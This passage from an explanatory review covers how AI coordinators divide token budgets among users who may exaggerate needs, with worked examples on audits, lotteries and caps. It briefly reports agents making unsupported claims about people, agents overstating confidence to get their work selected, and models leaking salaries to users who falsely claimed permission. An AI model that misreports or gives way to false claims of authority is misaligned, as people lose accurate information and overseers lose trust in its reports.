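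Separate agents can also introduce false information that no user supplied. In the personal assistant setting, 58% of Opus 5 team runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 team runs contained at least one claim about a person that the agent's information did not support. These claims may have been mistakes rather than attempts to win something for a user. The researchers used Opus 5 to identify the claims in both models' runs, and did not check its judgments against human judgments or establish that the claims made the outcomes worse.

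### What the experiment assumes about users

In one token budget scenario, four users have jobs that need 288 million tokens, and the budget is 100 million. None of them gives a number for how important their work is. They describe deadlines and consequences instead:

- Nadia has 40 tests that an executive review will rely on, and each missing test leaves a question open.
- Viktor wants ten experiments for the final version of a paper, though the later ones add less.
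- Omar has 40 routine checks and is willing to drop as many as necessary.
- Rosa has a two-stage software build for an experiment she hasn't scheduled, and says "Friday is genuinely fine".

The researchers gave each job a value that matched these descriptions and scored the allocation by the value of the finished jobs. The coordinator did not know the values and had to infer priorities from a summary of the four requests. All four users were honest, so the coordinator could safely trust what they said. The 64% score therefore measures how well Opus 5 acted on honest reports, and the experiment does not show how a coordinator would handle users who overstate their needs.

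A made-up example with the same budget and token needs as this scenario shows what one false deadline could do. Each million tokens of work finished tonight is worth 3 points to Nadia, 2 to Viktor, 1 to Omar and 0.5 to Rosa. The coordinator picks the jobs that seem to have the highest total value. Rosa writes that her experiment starts at nine tomorrow morning and can't go ahead without the build. The coordinator believes her and values her work at 4 points per million tokens.

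| User | Tokens, honest reports | True value | Tokens, Rosa overstates | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 72 million | 216 | 9 million | 27 |
| Viktor | 27 million | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| Omar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rosa | 0 | 0 | 90 million | 45 |
| Total | 99 million | 270 | 99 million | 72 |

Rosa gains 45 points, and the others lose 243. If all four users claim an emergency, the coordinator can no longer identify the most important work. If it then takes the users in random order and funds as much of each one's work as still fits, the total averages about 159 points, assuming each stage of Rosa's build needs half of her tokens.

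### How language models allocate

The example assumes that the coordinator believes Rosa, and there is little evidence on whether a language model would. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that models may favor assertive wording when users disagree, because their training assumes a single user. They did not test this directly. They gave 26 models tasks in which the right priorities were fixed in advance, such as putting a chief executive's order to stop a project above an engineer's request to continue it. Models often failed to follow these priorities when requests conflicted.

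One of their tests did include simulated users who falsely claimed permission to see confidential data, such as salaries, or pressured the model to reveal it. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) note in *Harness-MU* that only GPT-5.2 kept the data completely private, and they prevented the leaks by moving permission checks into ordinary code outside the model. Those checks work because an organization can list who may see a salary file, but it usually has no such list for checking whether a user's deadline is real.

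An earlier benchmark shows that a model's instructions can change how it allocates resources. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had 20 models assign tasks, which represented job opportunities, to 12 smaller language models. Giving more tasks to the most capable recipients raised efficiency, measured as successful answers relative to their cost, but made the distribution less equal.

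The researchers then promised ten of the models rewards for equality or threatened them with penalties for inequality. Either message raised the fairness score by an average of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while efficiency fell by 6 to 7 points from typical levels of about 45 to 70. These messages were in the allocator's own instructions, so the result does not show that a recipient could get a larger share by pleading or threatening.

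Each recipient in the benchmark came with a rating of its general ability, and some of the strongest models relied on these ratings more than on how well recipients had performed. The ratings were real, but an allocator that relied on them this much would be easy to mislead if recipients wrote their own. The models tested are now old, so newer ones may behave differently.

Models and people also disagree about what is fair. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, showed several models the same cases that 150 people had judged. Each case described how four pirates had divided a treasure, and the participant said whether their own share was acceptable or whether they would swap it for another. The models' answers matched individual people's answers 55% to 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The models applied stricter standards of fairness than people did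 and almost never accepted a swap that made them worse off and someone else better off. Since the models judged only their own shares, the results are better evidence about proxies than about allocators. A proxy might object to a share that its user would accept.

Very few studies directly test exaggerated need, and no published experiment appears to have had users overstate their needs to a language model that divides a fixed budget among them. The nearest evidence concerns agents' own reports. Zhou and colleagues found that agents overstated their confidence when this helped a coordinator select their work. But *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) describes a simulated firm in which AI traders rarely misreported, even when false reports could have affected how much capital they received. Only the founder's instructions stressed competitive pressure, so the traders may have had less reason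 to lie.

### Facts and tastes

Rosa lied about when her experiment starts, a fact the coordinator could check by looking at her calendar or asking a colleague. It couldn't check in the same way how much she minds waiting until Friday, because that is a matter of taste. The personal assistant scenarios contain both kinds of request. For example, one person has to eat early because of a medication schedule, which a prescription could confirm, while another wants only a side dish, a preference that no document could confirm.

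If an allocator gives more weight to facts, people have a reason to present their tastes as facts. Someone who just likes to eat early might invent a medication schedule. Checking can prevent this, but it takes effort and may require people to reveal private information. For tastes, the allocator has to make people give something up when they exaggerate, or use a rule under which exaggerating doesn't help. The food banks, for instance, bid with an artificial currency, so they had to give up one truckload to bid more for another.

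An allocator can sometimes estimate how common false claims are without checking each one. *Disentangling Misreporting from Genuine Adaptation in Strategic Settings* relies on real changes having further effects that invented ones lack. If most people who claim a nine o'clock deadline don't open their results until the afternoon, many of the deadlines were probably false. The method estimates only the average amount of misreporting, so it can't identify who lied.

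### Audits with penalties

Checking every claim is often too expensive. The US Supplemental Security Income program, for example, pays monthly benefits only to people with less than $2,000 in countable assets, and the agency can verify only some applications. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies how to choose which claims to audit. In its model, the allocator announces how often it will audit each level of claim, and anyone it catches lying pays a penalty at least as large as the payment they received.

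Let pay(k) be the payment for claim k, p(k) the chance of an audit and pen(k) the penalty. A person who makes the claim falsely can expect

pay(k) − p(k) × pen(k).

The best false claim gets the same amount for anyone who makes it, whatever they could honestly have claimed. The model's central result is that people therefore tell the truth if their honest claim would get them more than the best lie, and misreport if it would get them less.

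Suppose that honest claims of low, medium and high need pay 10, 30 and 60, and that the penalty is twice the payment.

| Medium claims audited | High claims audited | Best expected payoff from exaggerating | Who lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 40 | People with low or medium need |
| 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 | 20 | People with low need |
| 35% | 42% | 9.6 | Nobody |

Low claims need no audits here because nobody gains by understating their need. Making everyone honest isn't always worthwhile, since the extra audits may be a bigger loss to the allocator than the remaining lies. Das and colleagues give a fast method for finding a policy that is almost the best available. An exactly best policy may not exist because, in their model, people who are indifferent between honesty and lying do whatever is worst for the allocator. The allocator must therefore audit slightly more than the level that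 makes them indifferent, and it can always make that excess a little smaller.

An allocator might also wait to see the claims and audit more when unusually many people report high need. Das and colleagues prove that adjusting audits this way brings no advantage under their assumptions, which include a population so large that no single claim affects the overall pattern. The allocator can therefore publish fixed audit rates, which are simpler to run. But in their model, the allocator pays each claim separately. In a shared token budget, how much a user gains by lying also depends on what the other users claim.

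Colleagues who share a computing cluster can't usually fine one another, but they can exclude someone. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) proposes a scheme for repeated allocation in which anyone caught lying permanently loses access. The allocator sets each person's chance of being audited according to how much they would lose if excluded. Suppose Rosa gains 45 points from claiming a false deadline and expects 450 points from using the cluster in the future. She will be honest if the chance of an audit is above one in ten. If she is about to leave the lab and expects fewer than 45 points from future use, even a certain audit won't deter her if she keeps what she gained by lying.

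### When misrepresentation is costly

An audit doesn't help if people change the fact being checked. *Strategic classification* is the study of how people do this to get a better decision from an algorithm. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) gives a medical example. Under rules adopted in 2018, heart patients on a temporary balloon pump have higher priority for a transplant than those with a durable implanted pump, so the choice of treatment can move a patient up the list. An auditor would find that the patient has the balloon pump, but might not be able to tell whether the patient needed it.

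When people must pay to misreport, an allocator can take advantage of that. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) studies people who can pay a fixed amount per point to raise a score above its true level. The allocator wants to favor people with high true scores but also cares about everyone's benefit after subtracting what they paid. The paper's central result is that the allocator should often randomize among people with scores in the middle, giving those with higher scores better chances.

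Suppose that true scores in a large population are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that half of the people can receive an item worth 1 to them, and that each point someone adds to their score reduces their payoff by 0.05. If the highest scores win, people just above the middle have to inflate their scores to keep their places. In the end, it takes a score of 70 to win, and everyone whose true score is between 50 and 70 inflates it to 70. People below 50 would lose more by doing this than the item is worth.

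The allocator could use a lottery for scores between 40 and 60, where each point raises the chance of getting an item by 0.05, from 0 at 40 to 1 at 60. A person who inflates their score by a point loses exactly as much as the better chance is worth, so nobody gains by inflating. The table gives each person's benefit after subtracting any loss from inflation.

| True score | Highest scores win | Lottery from 40 to 60 |
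|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 55 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 65 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 70 or more | 1 | 1 |

Nobody is worse off under the lottery, and most people with scores between 40 and 70 are better off. But some items go to people with scores in the forties instead of the fifties, so an allocator that cares almost entirely about giving items to the highest scorers may accept the wasteful competition. Li and Qiu prove that within any range of scores, the best policy is either to remove the reason to inflate entirely or to let people compete fully. Lotteries remain useful even when many people compete for a single item, because a little randomness among the very best candidates saves them a great deal of effort.

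Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, find that rules designed only to direct resources to the right people usually lead some people to falsify their characteristics, even when the designer has taken falsification into account. This places a heavy burden on those who falsify. They also identify conditions under which the best rule gives people no reason to falsify.

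This approach offers little protection against pleading in a message, because writing a more desperate message takes almost no effort. In the lottery, each extra point claimed can raise a person's chance of getting an item by no more than the effort of faking that point offsets. If faking takes no effort, a higher claim can't raise the chance at all, and the allocator has to treat everyone alike or use other evidence.

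### Fixed rules that ignore pleading

A fixed rule can still respond to the amount people request. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) studies a planner who serves people one after another from a limited stock, as a charity did when distributing protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. The planner knows how needs vary in general but not what each person needs, and people dislike receiving more than they can use.

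If a planner tries to make the stock last by giving everyone 60% of their request, people have a reason to exaggerate, since someone who needs 30 units can get them by asking for 50. A cap avoids this for the same reason that max-min fairness does on a cluster. If the planner gives people what they request up to 40 units, someone who needs 30 has no use for more, and someone who needs 60 can't get more than 40 by exaggerating.

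Salamat and colleagues prove that when there are two recipients and excess supplies are only a minor burden, a cap is the best rule that keeps people honest. When excess is very burdensome, the planner can sometimes do better by offering small amounts and one large amount, with nothing in between. Some people with intermediate needs then choose a small amount to avoid the excess, which leaves more for the next person. The planner's score is based on the share of each person's need that is met, and in one example this approach raised it from 0.35 to 0.37.

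In simulations with three recipients, a planner who wrongly assumed honesty could lose much more than one who considered only rules that gave recipients no reason to lie. The loss was greatest when supplies were neither very scarce nor plentiful. But a cap works only if people have no use for more than they need. A researcher can usually find a use for spare tokens, just as cluster users can find work for idle machines.

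Simple rules can also compete with a language model's judgment when nobody lies. In Shi and colleagues' benchmark, a rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest so far scored 36.5 on a combined measure of fairness and efficiency. The best model scored 30.1, and assigning tasks at random beat 15 of the 20 models. The measure multiplies the fairness and efficiency scores, so it heavily penalizes unequal allocations and favors this kind of rule.

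In the example with Rosa, a fixed rule could divide the tokens equally and pass any share too small for a user's jobs to the other users. Rosa can't run even one stage on a quarter of the budget, so Nadia, Viktor and Omar get about 33 million tokens each. They finish work worth 194 points and have a few tokens left over. That is less than the 270 points the coordinator achieves with honest users, but more than the 72 it achieves when Rosa lies or the 159 when everyone claims an emergency. If the other three are always honest, the coordinator does better on average than the fixed rule as long as Rosa lies on fewer than about 38% of nights.
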